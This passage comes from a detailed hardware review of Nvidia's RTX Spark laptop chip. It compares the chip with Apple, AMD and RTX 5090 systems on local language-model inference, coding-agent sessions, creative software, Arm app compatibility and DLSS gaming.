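Two other things probably explain the fourfold difference. An agent task includes a lot of reading, which depends on computing power, and the total time covers both reading and writing. The two machines also ran different software, and according to TweakPC, both German labs warned that this makes it hard to compare the hardware directly. Someone who mostly chats with a model, typing short questions and reading long answers, shouldn't expect anything like a fourfold difference between these chips.

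*NVIDIA DGX Spark vs. Apple Silicon* (Aleinikov, 2026) gives the GB10's bandwidth as 273 GB/s, compared with 614 GB/s for the M5 Max, which Apple sells in the MacBook Pro. The table shows the theoretical maximum tokens per second that the formula gives for each machine. Real speeds will be lower.

| Machine | Memory bandwidth | Qwen3.8 27B, Q4_K_M | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | 256 GB/s | 16 | 51 |
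| RTX Spark (N1X) | 273 GB/s | 17 | 55 |
| MacBook Pro, M5 Max | 614 GB/s | 38 | 123 |
| Laptop with RTX 5090, 24GB | 896 GB/s | 56 | does not fit |

So a MacBook Pro with an M5 Max should write text more than twice as fast as an RTX Spark laptop. Tom's Hardware similarly expected the Mac Studio, which it lists at 546 GB/s of memory bandwidth, to be faster than the DGX Spark for people who only want to generate text.

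*NVIDIA DGX Spark vs Mac Studio vs RTX-4080* reports an exception. With gpt-oss-120b, a Mac Studio wrote only 34 tokens per second against the DGX Spark's 41, although Apple's higher memory bandwidth should have made it faster. The Mac's speed fell to 6 tokens per second as the context grew. Reading the KV cache can't explain such a steep drop, because gpt-oss-120b has an unusually small one. The Mac more likely ran short of memory or had a software problem. The result is weak evidence against Apple's bandwidth advantage, but it does show that higher bandwidth doesn't guarantee faster text generation.

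### Several requests at once

A chip that is waiting for memory has spare computing power, and there are two ways to use it. One is to process several requests at once. For each layer, the chip fetches the weights once and applies them to the next token of every request, so reading the model once produces several tokens instead of one.

In StorageReview's tests, the ASUS mini PC's total output roughly tripled, from 13.1 to 40.0 tokens per second, when it handled eight requests at once instead of one. Each of the eight got 5 tokens per second, less than half the speed of a single request running alone.

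Each round of eight tokens took 200 milliseconds, compared with 76 for a single token. If fetching the weights took all the time, eight requests would each run as fast as one alone, and the total would have been over 100 tokens per second. But each round also requires eight times as much arithmetic, and the chip has to read a separate KV cache for each request. Reading the prompts may have added time too, if StorageReview included it in the measurement.

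Computing power starts to matter when a machine serves several requests at once, so the ranking changed. Corsair's desktop was well ahead with one request, but its total speed rose only 79% with eight, and both RTX Spark mini PCs overtook it.

Generating several texts at once helps a small team that shares a machine, and it can help a single user whose AI agent splits a job into parts that run side by side. It doesn't help someone who asks one question and waits for the answer. If an agent needed eight texts of 1,000 tokens each, the ASUS would take about ten minutes to write them one after another and a little over three minutes to write them together, at the speeds StorageReview measured.

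Mixture-of-experts models benefit less from a handful of parallel requests. Each request's next token may need different experts, so the chip must fetch more weights in every round and can share fewer of them between requests. But all requests use the same attention layers, and in gpt-oss-120b these and the output layer make up more than half of what the chip reads for a token.

### Multi-token prediction

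The other way to use the spare computing power does help a single user. Multi-token prediction gets more than one token out of each reading of the weights by guessing what comes next. It is a form of speculative decoding, which works in three steps:

1. A small, fast draft model, often just an extra layer or two attached to the main model, proposes the next few tokens.
2. The main model checks all of these tokens in one pass. Since it already has the proposed text in front of it, it can process the tokens together, much as it would process a prompt.
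3. The program keeps the proposed tokens up to the first one that the main model rejects. It replaces that one with the main model's own choice and starts again from there.

Every pass produces at least one token, so a wrong guess wastes only a little time. The main model accepts or replaces each guessed token, and a correct implementation keeps the quality of the text the same.

The gain depends on how often the guesses are right. If the draft model proposes *k* tokens and the main model accepts each with probability *p*, the average number of tokens per pass is

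1 + *p* + *p*² + … + *p*ᵏ

With three proposed tokens and an 80% chance of accepting each one, the model produces an average of 2.95 tokens per pass. At 40%, the average is 1.62. The actual speed-up is lower because drafting and checking take time. It is usually greater for predictable text, such as program code, than for something like a poem.

In its May announcement for developers, Nvidia reported that multi-token prediction, combined with other improvements to llama.cpp, made two earlier 27B versions of Qwen up to twice as fast. The 35B versions, which are mixture-of-experts models, became up to 60% faster. They probably gained less because the proposed tokens may need different experts, in which case the checking pass has to read more weights.

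Nvidia measured these gains on a GeForce RTX 5090, a desktop card with far more bandwidth and computing power than the N1X. If speed also doubled on RTX Spark machines, the ASUS mini PC would run Qwen3.8 27B at about 26 tokens per second instead of 13. That would exceed the formula's limit of 17, which applies only when each reading of the weights produces a single token. It is uncertain whether the N1X would gain as much, though it also has plenty of unused computing power when it generates text for one user.

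The closest figures for this chip design come from the DGX Spark, and each reflects several changes at once. Nvidia reports that Qwen 3.6 35B ran 2.6 times as fast in vLLM, another program for running models, as with another developer's earlier NVFP4 files. The changes included new model files, faster code and better support for multi-token prediction. In a separate test on two linked DGX Sparks, Nvidia also got a 2.6-fold gain with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model by combining speculative decoding with a switch from eight-bit weights to NVFP4. The switch to NVFP4 alone would account for a good part of that gain, because it nearly halves the data the chip has to read.

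Multi-token prediction and parallel requests use the same spare computing power. With eight requests running, an RTX Spark machine has less of it left for checking guesses, so their speed gains don't simply multiply. Turning on multi-token prediction makes sense for a user who mostly has one conversation at a time, if the model and the program support it, but it may add little speed on a machine that serves a whole team.

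## How fast they read long prompts and run agents

A model must read the whole prompt before it starts to answer. This takes a fraction of a second for a one-line question. But a coding assistant may send tens of thousands of tokens at a time, and the wait for the first word can then be longer than the time the model takes to write the answer.

### Why computing power matters more here

Prompt processing speed depends mainly on computing power because the chip uses each weight it fetches for many tokens at once. The program llama.cpp processes prompts in batches of 512 tokens by default, so the chip fetches each weight once for every 512 tokens instead of once for each token.

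Fetching the weights of Qwen3.8 27B in Q4_K_M takes 59 milliseconds. Each token needs about 54 billion operations, so a batch of 512 tokens needs 27.6 trillion. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, cites an estimate of 100 trillion operations per second for the DGX Spark. (Nvidia advertises a petaflop, ten times as much, but for FP4 arithmetic.) At 100 trillion operations per second, the arithmetic takes 276 milliseconds, almost five times as long as fetching the weights. The arithmetic and the fetching would take equally long with a batch of about 110 tokens, and faster memory hardly helps with batches larger than that.

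Mixture-of-experts models reuse each weight across fewer tokens in a batch. Qwen3-Coder 30B sends each token to 8 of its 128 experts, so in a batch of 512 tokens each expert handles only 32 on average. Larger batches reduce the problem by giving each expert more tokens.

### Time to first token on two laptops

Time to first token is the delay between sending a prompt and seeing the first token of the answer. If the model is already in memory, it is roughly:

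time to first token = prompt tokens ÷ prompt-processing speed

The most detailed results come from two 64GB laptops with the full N1X. In Microsoft's *Qwen3.8-27B on a Lenovo laptop*, Wuyi Weng, who works at Microsoft, tested a pre-release Lenovo Yoga 9n 2-in-1 that Lenovo had provided. In *Qwen3-Coder 30B on a Surface Laptop Ultra*, Wiggers repeated two of the tests on Microsoft's laptop with a different AI model and simpler software.

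The Lenovo read a long prompt at 1,033 tokens per second. At that speed, a 50,000-token prompt (about 38,000 words) would take 48 seconds. The table compares the two laptops, with speeds in tokens per second.

| | Surface Laptop Ultra | Lenovo Yoga 9n |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-Coder 30B (mixture of experts) | Qwen3.8 27B (dense) |
| Format | Q4_K_M | NVFP4 |
| Software | Ollama | vLLM, with speculative decoding |
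| Length of the long prompt | 100,589 tokens | about 100,000 tokens |
| Prompt-processing speed | 687 | 1,033 |
| Time to first token | 146 seconds | about 97 seconds* |
| Writing speed, short prompt | 90.9 | 44.7 |
| Writing speed, long prompt | 19.7 | 44.3 |

\* Calculated from the speed.

The Surface generated text twice as fast as the Lenovo after a short prompt, but less than half as fast after a long one. It also took almost two and a half minutes to start responding to the long prompt.

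The software accounts for some of the Lenovo's lead in reading. According to vLLM (2026), the project behind the program, the NVFP4 format improves prompt processing on the DGX Spark, while writing speed still depends on the number of active parameters. *Measured inference benchmarks on a single DGX Spark*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, compares the two programs more directly. It reports that Qwen3-Coder-Next took 215 milliseconds to produce its first token in Ollama and 104 in vLLM with an identical prompt, although the two programs used different four-bit files.

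The formula doesn't include the time a model takes to load. *DGX Spark vs. Strix Halo*, an owner's 2025 comparison, reported that gpt-oss-120b took 100 seconds to load on the DGX Spark and 22 seconds on an AMD machine. Later software may have closed that gap, but anyone who switches between large models will still have to wait for them to load.

### Why both phases slow down as the context fills

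Qwen3-Coder read more slowly than Qwen3.8 27B, even though it uses only about 3.3 billion parameters per token, an eighth as many. This is probably because attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the work per token grows with the context, while the work of applying the weights stays the same.

Qwen3-Coder has 48 layers with 32 attention heads of size 128. A head needs about 512 operations to compare a token with one earlier token and use the result, which comes to 786,432 operations across all heads and layers. After about 8,400 tokens, attention takes more arithmetic than the weights do. Over a prompt of 100,589 tokens, the average token needs:

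- 6.6 billion operations for the weights
- 39.6 billion operations for attention

The total of 46 billion is close to the 54 billion that Qwen3.8 27B needs for its weights alone. The mixture-of-experts design saves little work with a prompt this long, though it should help far more with a prompt of a few thousand tokens.

Doubling a prompt's length therefore more than doubles the time to first token. In *What prompt processing speed can one expect above 500k ctx?*, another thread on Nvidia's forum, DGX Spark owners compared speeds in llama.cpp:

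| Tokens read | Without Flash Attention | With Flash Attention |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 1,234 tokens per second | 2,158 tokens per second |
| 64,000 | 819 tokens per second | 2,025 tokens per second |
| 256,000 | | 1,600 tokens per second |
| Beyond 256,000 | | 992 tokens per second |

Flash Attention computes attention in small blocks that stay in the chip's fast caches. Doubling the prompt cut the speed by a third without Flash Attention, but by only 6% with it. At 64,000 tokens, turning it on made the machine two and a half times as fast. The results for the longest prompts are less directly comparable because they came from another owner using a different version of the program.

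At those speeds, the DGX Spark would need about 15 minutes to read a million-token prompt. That assumes 160 seconds for the first 256,000 tokens and, optimistically, a steady 992 tokens per second for the rest. Nvidia lists the DGX Spark's prompt-processing speeds only for inputs of 2,048 tokens, which are too short to show this slowdown.

The growing KV cache slows writing down. Qwen3-Coder's cache takes 98 kilobytes per token of context, so after the Surface's long prompt it held 9.9GB, about five times as much data as the active weights. Reading that much takes 36 milliseconds at 273 GB/s, which is close to the 40-millisecond increase in Wiggers's results, from 11 to 51 milliseconds per token.

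(Both laptops have LPDDR5X-9400 memory. With a 256-bit connection, that would give them a bandwidth of 301 GB/s, 10% more than the specification database lists for the N1X. The cache would then take 33 milliseconds to read.)

The Lenovo barely slowed down. Qwen3.8 27B appears to need at most 35 kilobytes of cache per token, based on the memory the laptop had left for a full context of 262,144 tokens. Speculative decoding also helps, because the chip reads the cache less often. For long documents, a model's cache size may matter more than its number of active parameters.

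### Compared with AMD and Apple

The best evidence on context length comes from the DGX Spark. Tom's Hardware used llama.cpp to compare it with the Corsair AI Workstation 300, a mini PC with AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395, on Llama 3.1 8B, two sizes of Gemma 3, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Nvidia's machine processed prompts much faster, and its advantage in time to first token grew as the context got longer. It usually generated text faster too. The results were closest on the dense Gemma 3 27B, which ran slowly on both machines.

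In a second test, Tom's Hardware measured the energy each machine used to write 4,096 tokens with one of OpenAI's gpt-oss models (the review names the 120B version in one place and the 20B version in another). With an empty context, the machines used about the same amount. At the longest contexts tested, the AMD system took twice as long and used twice as much energy per token.

The two machines' memory bandwidth differs by only 7%, which is too little to explain this. Attention over a long context takes a lot of arithmetic as well as memory reads, and its speed depends heavily on how well the code is tuned for the chip. Nvidia has an advantage in both computing power and software.

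Later tests on RTX Spark point in the same direction but don't confirm the twofold gap. The Surface Laptop Ultra was almost four times as fast in Hardwareluxx's agent test, but that test used a small model and different software on each machine. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison at increasing context lengths on an RTX Spark laptop.

A laptop's lead in reading prompts would probably be smaller than the DGX Spark's. Tom's Hardware saw the DGX Spark's graphics processor run at about 2,450 MHz, while the Lenovo laptop's stayed near 2,000 MHz during a long session. Reading speed depends on clock speed, so the laptop might read prompts almost a fifth slower.

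Apple's chips can be compared on specifications, but there is no matching test on an RTX Spark laptop. Willison cites an estimate from the software company EXO that lists Apple's M3 Ultra desktop chip at 26 trillion operations per second and 819 GB/s of memory bandwidth. On those figures, the DGX Spark should read prompts almost four times as fast as the M3 Ultra but write at a third of its speed. Aleinikov, who also worked from specifications and published benchmarks, likewise puts the DGX Spark ahead on long prompts and Apple ahead in writing.

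This may not hold for the newest MacBook Pro. Apple added matrix multiplication units to the graphics cores of its M5 chips, which should make them much faster at processing prompts than earlier Apple chips. It is still unclear how an M5 Max compares with an N1X on a 100,000-token prompt.

### Why agents depend on reading speed

An AI agent is a program that lets a model carry out a task in many steps. It sends the model instructions, the task and a list of tools. The model replies with an action, such as opening a file or running a test. The agent carries out the action, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back for the next step, because the model by itself keeps nothing between requests.

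Weng had OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, review two software projects on the Lenovo for three hours. In the first 33 minutes, the agent sent 45 requests averaging 51,000 input tokens each, or 2.3 million in total. The model wrote only 38,000 tokens, about one for every 60 tokens of input.

At 1,033 tokens per second, reading all of this would have taken 37 minutes, longer than the whole session. The reading took far less time because vLLM keeps the KV cache from earlier requests. When a new prompt begins with the same text, it reuses the stored results and processes only the rest. Microsoft reports that 92% of the input came from this prefix cache.

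That left about 184,000 tokens, or three minutes of reading. The average request contained only about 4,100 new tokens, which is consistent with the typical wait of two to three seconds for the first token. Without the cache, each step would have started with a wait of about 49 seconds.

The method works only if the beginning of the prompt stays exactly the same, because the stored results for each token depend on all the tokens before it. If an agent puts the current time at the top of its instructions, or replaces old parts of the conversation with a summary, the laptop has to process everything after the change again. The first request on a large project also has no stored results to reuse.

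With a working cache, writing takes most of the time. At the 27 tokens per second that Weng measured, writing 38,000 tokens takes 23 minutes, while reading takes three. A MacBook Pro with an M5 Max has about twice the memory bandwidth and might well finish such a session sooner if its software reuses the prompt equally well. RTX Spark's fast prompt processing helps most when an agent keeps opening new material.

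Too small a context limit can also spoil an agent's work. Nvidia advises users of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to allow at least 32,000 tokens, and preferably 64,000 if they have the memory. Wiggers found that Ollama cuts a prompt that exceeds its context setting to about half, with no warning except in the server log. An agent could lose its instructions or part of a file this way, and the user might blame the model.

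Running several agents in parallel is harder. Weng found that the Lenovo suits one session at a time and that parallel subagents have to queue. Its cache had room for only one request of the maximum length. Speed with parallel requests also depends on the program. In the forum comparison on the DGX Spark, eight simultaneous requests raised Qwen3-Coder-Next's total output from 74.8 to 289 tokens per second in vLLM, but output stayed at about 60 in Ollama.

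### What testers got out of local agents

Weng's trial is the most informative one on an RTX Spark laptop. The machine served the agent at a steady speed for three hours, while its graphics processor averaged 41 watts and peaked at 67°C. Weng calls the laptop practical for local coding agents and names three requirements, all of which it met: fast enough replies, room for the whole conversation, and steady, cool operation. None of these requirements covers the quality of the agent's code reviews.

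Willison calls Qwen3.8 27B excellent but says it wildly overthinks things by default. Overthinking delays an agent more than a chat, because long reasoning can add minutes to every step and an agent may need dozens of steps.

Wiggers recommends Ollama on the Surface for chat, small edits and short agent tasks. He considers the Lenovo's vLLM setup better for an agent that resends a 100,000-token conversation at every step. That setup takes more work because it involves Docker and the Windows Subsystem for Linux, while Ollama needs one installer and one command.

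Benchmark.pl's *Laptop, który pracuje zamiast ciebie* ("A laptop that works instead of you", 2026), a Polish review of the ASUS ProArt P16, is more enthusiastic. It calls the platform a breakthrough for ordinary users and small creators who want an agent on their own machine. This verdict is hard to weigh against Weng's without comparable tasks and timings.

No reviewer appears to have compared an RTX Spark laptop with a leading cloud model on the same coding task. Weng does compare the cost of running Qwen3.8 27B on the laptop and on a rented cloud machine. A machine with Nvidia's H100, a data center graphics processor, rents for $6.98 to $10.12 an hour, or about $21 to $30 for a three-hour session. Someone who works this way every day could recover the price of a laptop within a year or so, though the H100 would be much faster. Most developers instead pay for a stronger cloud model by subscription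 or by the token, and the quality of the finished code matters more to them than hourly hardware prices.

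## Creative work: rendering, video, photos and image generation

Creative programs use more parts of the chip than language models do. A single video export may use the graphics cores for effects, a media engine for compression and the processor for much of the rest, so a laptop can be very fast in one program and average in another.

| Part of the chip | Typical creative work | Tests that mainly measure it |
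|---|---|---|
| Graphics cores and ray-tracing units | 3D rendering, video effects, color correction | Blender, set to render on the graphics processor |
| Media engines | Reading and writing compressed video | Exports to H.264, HEVC or AV1 |
| Processor cores | Opening files, many photo filters, older plug-ins | Geekbench, 7-Zip, Cinebench's processor test |
| Tensor cores | Generating images and video, AI masks, removing noise | Image generators such as Flux |

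In a similar verdict for HotHardware, Chiappetta praises the chip's graphics and AI performance, calls the processor's multi-core performance solid, and lists low single-thread scores as a weakness.

### 3D rendering

Rendering turns a 3D scene into a finished picture. Cycles, the main render engine in the free program Blender, does this by path tracing. It sends rays into the scene through each pixel, finds the first surface each ray hits, calculates the color there from the material and textures, and follows the ray to the next surface. It averages many such paths to get each pixel's final color.

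The ray-tracing units find where rays hit objects, and the graphics cores calculate how the materials look there. The Tensor cores can then run an AI denoiser, which removes grain from the picture so the renderer needs fewer rays. Notebookinfo lists 48 ray-tracing units and 192 Tensor cores for the full N1X. The smaller version probably has a sixth fewer of each, in line with its graphics cores, and could take up to 20% longer to render the same picture.

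In Blender, the N1X was 20% faster than Apple's M6, according to TweakPC's summary of the German reviews. The summary doesn't give the Blender version, scene or settings. It lists the Apple chip only as the M6, which would normally mean the base model rather than a Pro or Max version with more graphics cores.

If so, the lead is smaller than expected. In June, Notebookcheck predicted that the N1X's graphics processor would land between the M5 Pro and the M5 Max in creative programs, and a chip of that class should beat a base M6 by more than 20%. Blender's developers were still optimizing the program for RTX Spark at launch, which may have lowered the result.

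Memory can matter more than speed in a large scene. An uncompressed texture of 8,192 × 8,192 pixels at four bytes per pixel takes up 268MB, so about 30 would fill a graphics card with 8GB of memory, before counting the scene's geometry. Blender can keep some of the data in main memory, but a separate card then has to fetch it over a much slower connection, and the render may slow down sharply or fail.

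Nvidia promises that RTX Spark laptops can handle 3D scenes larger than 90GB, but only the most expensive ones have enough memory. TweakPC reports that the graphics processor can use up to 96GB on a 128GB laptop and up to 48GB on a 64GB one. A 90GB scene would therefore leave only 6GB free for graphics on the 128GB laptop. A more ordinary 30GB scene would fit on a 64GB laptop but not in the 24GB of a laptop RTX 5090, although the RTX 5090 would be much faster with any scene that fits.

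Microsoft says the Surface Laptop Ultra shows up to 5.1 times as many frames per second as a MacBook Pro with an M5 Pro when previewing work in Unreal Engine 5, a program for building games and real-time 3D scenes. That figure includes DLSS Frame Generation, which uses AI to add frames between the ones the chip renders. If Microsoft used a mode that turns each rendered frame into four, the Surface rendered only about 1.3 times as many frames as the Mac. The generated frames make camera movement look smoother, but they don't speed up a final render in Blender.

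### Video editing and encoding

Video files are compressed, so an editing program has to decode them before it can show or change them. Media engines are circuits built to decode video and compress the finished film, which leaves the processor and graphics cores free for other work. A fast H.264 export is therefore weak evidence of how well the laptop would handle a 3D scene.

Adobe has rebuilt Premiere for RTX Spark. In June, Microsoft showed Windows Central's Bowden a demo in which the new version rendered a scene much faster than the standard one (*Surface Laptop Ultra might be the best laptop ever made*). The demo compared two versions of Premiere, not two computers, so a large gain could mean that the new version is excellent or that the standard version made poor use of the chip.

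Microsoft's product page also mentions faster AI tools, such as Premiere's Object Mask, which finds an object in a shot and follows its outline. Editors who spend hours cutting people out of backgrounds would notice the speedup every day, but those who mostly trim interviews might never use the tool.

Results from older machines help to show which footage suits Nvidia's hardware. Puget Systems, an American workstation builder, publishes a Premiere benchmark and collects scores from its users. Its database compares the laptop version of the GeForce RTX 5070 with Apple's M4 Pro:

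| Premiere test | RTX 5070 laptop | M4 Pro, 20 graphics cores | RTX 5070 compared with M4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 10,164 | 7,619 | 33% higher |
| Long-GOP footage | 90.1 | 66.8 | 35% higher |
| Intraframe footage | 104.2 | 116.9 | 11% lower |
| RAW footage | 200.8 | 121.8 | 65% higher |

Long-GOP formats, common in phones and many cameras, store a complete picture only occasionally and record the changes in between. Intraframe formats compress every picture separately. They include Apple's ProRes, which Apple's media engines handle directly, which probably explains the M4 Pro's lead there. RAW footage contains data straight from the camera's sensor, and the graphics cores do much of the processing that turns it into a picture.

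An RTX Spark laptop could show a similar pattern, because its graphics performance is close to the laptop RTX 5070's. Its scores could still differ considerably, because Premiere also uses the processor, and GeForce laptops have x86 chips, unlike RTX Spark. The M4 Pro is also older than the chips in current MacBook Pros. An overall score may overstate or understate performance for an editor who works in ProRes, so the intraframe result is more useful.

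The shared memory should also help with high-resolution video. A 12K frame of 12,288 × 6,480 pixels takes up 1.27GB if the program stores four 32-bit values per pixel, as color-correction software often does. Noise reduction that compares five frames would need 6.4GB just to hold them. That is most of the memory on an 8GB graphics card but a small part of the memory in even a 32GB RTX Spark laptop. As far as memory is concerned, Nvidia's claim that the platform can edit 12K video is plausible, though smooth playback also depends on the media engines, the drive and the effects in use.

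### The processor and photo editing

The N1X has ten fast Cortex-X925 cores and ten power-efficient Cortex-A725 cores. Both are Arm designs two or three generations old, according to TweakPC. TweakPC also reports that ComputerBase found the chip clearly behind Qualcomm's Snapdragon X2 Elite and Apple's M5 and M6 in single-thread tests, which use only one core. Across Cinebench, 7-Zip and AIDA64, the N1X ranked in the upper middle of the field.

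Tom's Guide's *I benchmarked Nvidia's RTX Spark* reached a similar result, with Apple ahead in processor tests and Nvidia's graphics processor at the top of its charts. Before the launch, a Geekbench listing reported by TweakTown had suggested the same pattern, as had a leaked Surface Laptop Ultra Cinebench score that Notebookcheck compared with its own database.

| Test | Result for the 20-core N1X | Compared with other chips |
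|---|---|---|
| Geekbench, before launch | 2,570 single-core, 23,126 multi-core | A little behind the Snapdragon X2 Elite, ahead of the Ryzen AI Max+ 395 in multi-core |
| Cinebench 2026, before launch | Level with the Ryzen AI Max+ 395 and Intel's Core Ultra X9 388H | Snapdragon X2 Elite and M5 Max noticeably faster in single-core and multi-core |
| Cinebench, 7-Zip and AIDA64, finished laptop | Upper midfield | Clearly behind Apple and Qualcomm in single-thread tests |

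The Surface in the Cinebench leak had a sustained power limit of 80 watts and a short-term limit of 95 watts. A thinner laptop whose maker set the limit at 45 watts would probably score lower in the multi-core test, where all the cores draw power at once, but its single-core score should drop less.

In Geekbench, all 20 cores together scored nine times as high as one. Software that splits its work well can use much of that extra speed, for example when exporting hundreds of photos or compressing video without a media engine. But much of photo editing, such as opening a large file, running a script or applying an older filter, relies mainly on a single core because each step may depend on the one before. A MacBook Pro should feel quicker in such tasks.

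Photoshop mixes both kinds of work, and its AI features add a third. Microsoft says several of these features run faster on RTX Spark, including the Remove Tool, which erases an object and fills in the background. Suppose a retouching job takes 100 seconds, 30 of them in AI tools. If the optimized version halves the AI time, as Nvidia's "up to twice as fast" would allow, the job still takes 85 seconds. A Photoshop benchmark made up mostly of classic filters would barely show the gain.

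### Generating images and video

Image generation showed the widest gap of any creative test. Hardwareluxx ran a model that TweakPC calls Flux 2 Small 4B and got 37.7 images per minute on the Surface Laptop Ultra, compared with 5.4 on AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395.

The test has little to do with memory size. A model with 4 billion parameters takes up 8GB at 16 bits and 2GB at 4 bits, so it would run on many ordinary graphics cards. Bandwidth doesn't explain the result either, since it is nearly the same on both chips.

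These image generators, called diffusion models, start with random noise and remove a little of it in each of several steps. The model works on the whole image in every step, so it uses each weight thousands of times after fetching it once. Computing power therefore determines the speed, as it does when a language model processes a prompt.

Hardwareluxx's 1.6 seconds for Flux 2 Small is close to the 1.3 seconds that a rough calculation gives. The model is probably Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2 klein ("klein" is German for "small"), which needs only four steps. It divides a 1,024 × 1,024-pixel image into 4,096 patches. With two operations per parameter and patch, each step takes about 33 trillion operations, and four steps take 131 trillion. That works out to 1.3 seconds at the 100 trillion operations per second that Willison cites for the DGX Spark. TweakPC doesn't give the resolution, the number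 of steps or the number format, so the agreement may be partly luck.

The same calculation suggests that AMD's result depended heavily on software. The Ryzen AI Max+ 395's graphics processor can in theory perform nearly 60 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it should need a little over two seconds per image, but it took five times as long. As in Hardwareluxx's agent test, the two machines ran different AI software. It is fair to conclude that image generation works well on RTX Spark today, but not that Nvidia's hardware is seven times as fast as AMD's.

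The large memory matters for bigger models. The full 90GB version of FLUX 2 fits on a DGX Spark and would just fit in the 96GB available to the graphics processor in a 128GB laptop. No laptop graphics card can hold it at full precision. At four bits per weight, its 32 billion parameters take up about 16GB, which a laptop RTX 5090 could hold if the program unloads the separate model that processes the user's prompt.

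A model that fits may still be slow. By the calculation above, each step with the full FLUX 2 takes 262 trillion operations, so an image with 28 steps would take about 73 seconds. That is acceptable for a finished picture but tedious when trying out dozens of ideas. The small model would be better for that first stage. Four-bit arithmetic could shorten the wait if the program supports it.

Video takes far more work because the model has to keep many frames consistent. Wan 2.1, an open video model, turns a five-second clip of 832 × 480 pixels into 32,760 patches, eight times as many as the image above. Applying the weights therefore takes eight times as much work, and attention, which compares every patch with every other, takes 64 times as much.

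Image and video generation should suit Nvidia's chip, and Microsoft says the Surface generates AI video up to 5.4 times as fast as a MacBook. That figure is a maximum, so the typical advantage may be smaller. The advantage also depends on whether the model has code written for Apple's chips, because developers of image and video models usually write for CUDA first. For people who want to try new models in the week they come out, this earlier support may matter more than the measured speed.

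### Which programs run on Arm

Notebookcheck reported before the launch that Photoshop and Premiere were due to run on RTX Spark from the first day. Nvidia's partners also include Blender, Blackmagic Design (maker of the video editor DaVinci Resolve), the video app CapCut, the image-generation program ComfyUI and OTOY (maker of the Octane renderer). A partnership doesn't guarantee a finished program, so it makes sense to check the current version of each one before buying.

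Adobe had optimized apps ready for the launch. Creative Bloq's *ASUS ProArt P14 (2026, RTX Spark) review*, published two days after the laptops went on sale, counts these apps among the machine's strengths but lists app compatibility as a problem, noting that some programs need updates. Quijano considers Windows on Arm mature for general software but not yet for specialized applications. Chiappetta's only compatibility complaint is about anti-cheat software in games.

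A native program avoids translation but may still render slowly if it makes poor use of the graphics processor and shared memory. Users can see which programs are native by adding the Architecture column to the Details tab of Windows Task Manager.

How much emulation slows a job depends on how much of the job runs on the processor. The graphics processor has its own instruction set and native driver, so its work doesn't pass through Prism. If an emulated program spends 80% of an export on the graphics processor and translation cuts the processor's speed by 30%, the export would take about 9% longer. A photo filter that runs entirely on the processor would take 43% longer. Because the N1X is already weak in single-thread work, the filter's slowdown would be more noticeable than on a MacBook or a Snapdragon laptop.

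Some tools won't work at all. Prism translates ordinary programs but not drivers, so a color calibration device, audio interface or graphics tablet may need an Arm driver from its maker. Plug-ins are another common obstacle, because a program built purely for Arm can't load x86 plug-ins. Microsoft's hybrid format, Arm64EC, lets a program mix the two, but the program's developer has to adopt it. Photoshop could therefore run faster than before but be unable to load a photographer's old filter.

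### The MacBook Pro comparison

Tom's Guide changed its verdict on RTX Spark between June and October. *I just tested Nvidia RTX Spark laptops for video editing*, based on a hands-on session before the launch, called the N1X "the silicon that actually can kill the MacBook." The writer, who normally uses an M5 MacBook Pro and had been carrying a separate Steam Deck for games, based that view on a version of Premiere tuned for the chip and on the laptops' ability to run games. In October, after using a finished laptop for a week and running its own benchmarks, which showed Apple's processors were faster, Tom's Guide wrote that RTX Spark is "not a MacBook Pro killer."

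Other reviewers also differ depending on which tests they weigh most. *RTX Spark laptops are being hailed as true MacBook Pro competitors* (Endicott, 2026) collects favorable reviews that stress AI and performance for creators. Tom's Guide's *Asus ProArt P16 (RTX Spark) review* calls it the ultimate laptop for AI creators, but notes its high price. TechRadar likes the platform as an all-rounder for games, creative work and coding.

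The skeptics don't dispute the graphics results. Hardawar thinks the platform is off to a good start but considers the ProArt P16 a laptop for AI fanatics. In *'It's a beast, but not at everything'*, a summary of Surface Laptop Ultra reviews, Udinmwen (2026) likewise concludes that its buyers need to be big fans of local AI. Both views make sense for someone whose programs rarely use the Tensor cores, because that person would pay for the chip's best feature and notice its weak single-thread speed every day.

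The ASUS laptops at least compete with Apple's for visual work in other ways. Creative Bloq found the ProArt P14 as clearly aimed at professionals as a 14-inch MacBook Pro. The P14 weighs 1.48kg, and its OLED touchscreen covered 97% of the P3 color range used in digital film and 94% of Adobe RGB, which photographers often use for print. It also has the full N1X with only 32GB of memory, which suits Blender or Photoshop users who don't need large AI models.

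Quijano found the larger P16 slightly inconvenient for people who often adjust brightness. ASUS recommends keeping the Windows brightness setting above 60% to avoid flicker and dimming the screen in a separate app, but the keyboard's brightness keys change the Windows setting.

Comparisons with Apple also depend heavily on which MacBook Pro the reviewer used. Microsoft chose the M5 Pro for its Unreal Engine comparison, ComputerBase tested the M5 and M6, and Notebookcheck's forecast put the N1X's graphics processor below the M5 Max. Nvidia's lead over Apple's smaller chips may therefore not hold against the M5 Max in Blender.

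## Games: frame rates and compatibility

In its launch release, Nvidia claims that big-budget games will run at 1440p (2,560 × 1,440 pixels) and more than 100 frames per second. It repeated this at its press briefing, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX Spark Superchip brings 120B-parameter local AI agents to Windows PCs* (2026). Sources differ on whether that frame rate depends on Nvidia's AI techniques. Wccftech's *RTX Spark laptops shown to run Pragmata and Alan Wake 2 fluidly* (2026) treats them as extras on top of the 100 frames, but Nvidia's release includes DLSS, one of those techniques, in the claim.

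### Rendered and generated frames

DLSS is a group of techniques that use AI to raise frame rates, reduce delay and improve the picture, according to NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX* page. Two of them affect the frame rate, in very different ways.

With upscaling, the chip renders the game at a lower resolution, and a neural network builds the full-size picture from that frame, earlier frames and data about how objects are moving. In DLSS's Quality mode, a 1440p game renders at about 1,707 × 960 pixels, or 44% of the full pixel count. In Performance mode, it renders a quarter. The picture may lose some fine detail, but every frame comes from the game, so the higher frame rate also makes the controls respond faster.

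With frame generation, the chip renders two frames and the network creates one or more frames to show between them. The second rendered frame appears only after the generated ones, which adds a delay, and a key press can change only rendered frames. DLSS 4 can insert up to three generated frames after each rendered one (4X), and DLSS 4.5 can insert up to five (6X).

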